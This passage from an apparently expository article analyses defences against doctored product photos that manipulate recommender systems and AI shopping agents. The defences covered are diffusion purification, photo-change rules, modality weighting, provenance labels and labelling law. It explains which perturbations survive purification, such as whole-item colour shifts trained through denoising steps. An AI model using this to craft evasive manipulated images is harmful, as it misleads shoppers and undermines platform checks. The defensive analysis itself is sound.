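Purifiers can miss changes made by a generator, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose natural photos lie on the horizontal axis, with the original at (0, 0), and an ideal purifier moves every photo straight back to that axis. If a pixel attack moves the photo to (1, 3), the purifier returns it to (1, 0), removing most of the change. If a generator moves the photo to (4, 0), it is still on the axis, so the purifier changes nothing. The shoe with a ridged sole is an example of the second case. Many real shoes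 have ridges, so a purifier's training would not teach it to remove them.

No known study directly tests purification on item photos made with diffusion models. Lin and colleagues added pixel noise to ordinary photos to attack an agent, not a recommender. We can still roughly predict how well purification would work, and the prediction differs between attacks.

IPDGI is probably the easier attack to remove, because Chen and colleagues most likely add only a faint pattern that changes pixels by about one level. Lin and colleagues' purifiers use the same kind of unconditional ImageNet model as IPDGI, but with ten times the noise that IPDGI most likely adds. At their setting of 0.2, a fifth of the way through the schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 74 levels. With that much noise, the pattern would stand out only about 5 times above chance, instead of 56 times, and the denoiser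 would then redraw most of the fine detail around it.

Images altered by AUV-Fusion should be harder to clean, because Ling and colleagues train the perturbation through the denoising steps, which favours changes that survive them. A purifier would use fresh noise and perhaps a different model, so it might still remove an altered weave, but it would be much less likely to remove a colour change across the whole shoe.

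The closest thing to evidence on this comes from Lin and colleagues' smooth noise patterns. After purification with Divide-and-Conquer, a median of 91% of the pattern's energy remained in the product photo. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much cleaning a picture needs. Its estimate rose by only about 1% when the smooth patterns were present, so it barely distinguished them from clean content.

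The agent still chose correctly on most of these pages after purification, so a change to an image can survive purification without misleading the agent. This is less reassuring for a recommender, because the agent had to recognise which photo showed the requested product, and a leftover tint doesn't turn one product into another. A recommender that has learned that its customers like brown shoes will give a browner shoe a higher score both before and after purification.

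Adding more noise doesn't solve this, because noise strong enough to erase false texture also erases real texture. In the same study, raising the uniform noise level from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the loss on clean pages from 4.0 to 15.5 points and slightly lowered robustness, to 81.7%.

If a ranker favours generated images, as some search models do, purifying the whole catalogue might also give all sellers the same advantage, because every photo would pass through the same diffusion model.

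### Rules for sellers

A platform can defend against some attacks by restricting changes to item photos. Liu and Larson suggest locking an item's photo once the item begins to collect interactions, which would block the gradual changes in Yuan and colleagues' attack. Limiting photo changes before that point would hamper Cohen and colleagues' method, which needs hundreds of uploads to read the ranking. Honest sellers also have reasons to replace a photo, such as new packaging, so a platform might allow a change but treat the item as new. These restrictions would not stop a seller from using an altered image as an item's first photo.

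Comparing several photos of the same item helps only if the seller doesn't control them all. Suppose the target in the first example has three photos with first features of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the last one altered. Averaging these features gives 0.4 and raises the item's score for Ana from 0.31 to 0.47, while taking the median leaves the score at 0.31. But a seller who can alter one photo can alter all three, and Liu and Larson warn that extra photos create more places where an attack could go unnoticed. Pictures from buyers or the manufacturer would be a better check, though a newly listed second-hand coat has neither.

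A platform can also give the photo less weight. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing* (2023) takes a related approach, balancing images against the other kinds of information about an item. Under VBPR, a smaller weight limits how much any photo can raise an item's score, but it also loses some of the benefit that He and McAuley measured for cold items. Under DVBPR, the whole score comes from the photo, so halving the weight halves every score and leaves the order unchanged. If the platform already reserves some places for new items, it could fill part of them by lottery, which a doctored photo can't influence but which also ignores product quality.

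### Why "made with AI" is a weak warning sign

Flagging every photo made or edited with an image generator misses EXPA and PRAC, which use no generator, and catches many honest sellers who use one to replace a cluttered background or fix the lighting. Suppose 30% of honest sellers' photos have been edited this way and one photo in a thousand is an attack made with a generator. Even a perfect detector of generated images would flag about 300 honest photos for each attack.

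Content Credentials, an industry standard for provenance labels, attach a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The record can show that someone used a generator, but not whether the image still matches the product, for example whether a shoe still has the right sole. Anyone can also remove the record by taking a screenshot.

Platforms and advertisers use generators to win attention too. Some train them with predicted click-through as the reward, which amounts to

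$$\max_{x'} \; \hat{c}(x') - \lambda\,D(x', x)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted click rate of the new picture $x'$ and $D$ penalises changes to the product in the original $x$. This has the same form as the seller's aim in AUV-Fusion, with clicks in place of the hit rate. Cherep and colleagues' editing loop, which optimised a model's choices instead of clicks, showed that this kind of search can work on people too.

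The formula therefore can't separate marketing from manipulation, but comparing predicted clicks with real ones can help. If a sunlit background raises both the predicted and the actual click rate, the picture appeals to shoppers, as predicted. If only the predicted rate rises, the picture exploits an error in the predictor. A company can produce such a picture by accident, since training a generator against a fixed predictor rewards exploiting its errors as much as appealing to shoppers. Platforms can check for this by scoring the picture with a second, independently trained model and by measuring real clicks.

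However, real clicks don't show whether an image is accurate. A bag that looks roomier than it is may attract many buyers, many of whom will return it. A platform needs to check separately whether the image matches the product. Returns and complaints are reliable evidence for this, but they come only after the sale.

Labelling law mostly addresses how a picture was made. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input, and it isn't clear whether the exemption would cover a photo designed to look unchanged. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, call for both visible and metadata labels. EXPA's noise comes from an ordinary image classifier, so rules for generated content may not cover it. EU consumer law addresses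 the harm more directly because it forbids misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics, whatever tool made the picture.

Amazon requires product photos to represent the product accurately and the main photo to have a pure white background. Although the background rule probably wasn't intended as a defence, the platform could use it to reset every background pixel to exact white, which would delete any noise hidden there. This would have little effect on SC-DAG, which concentrates its changes on the product.
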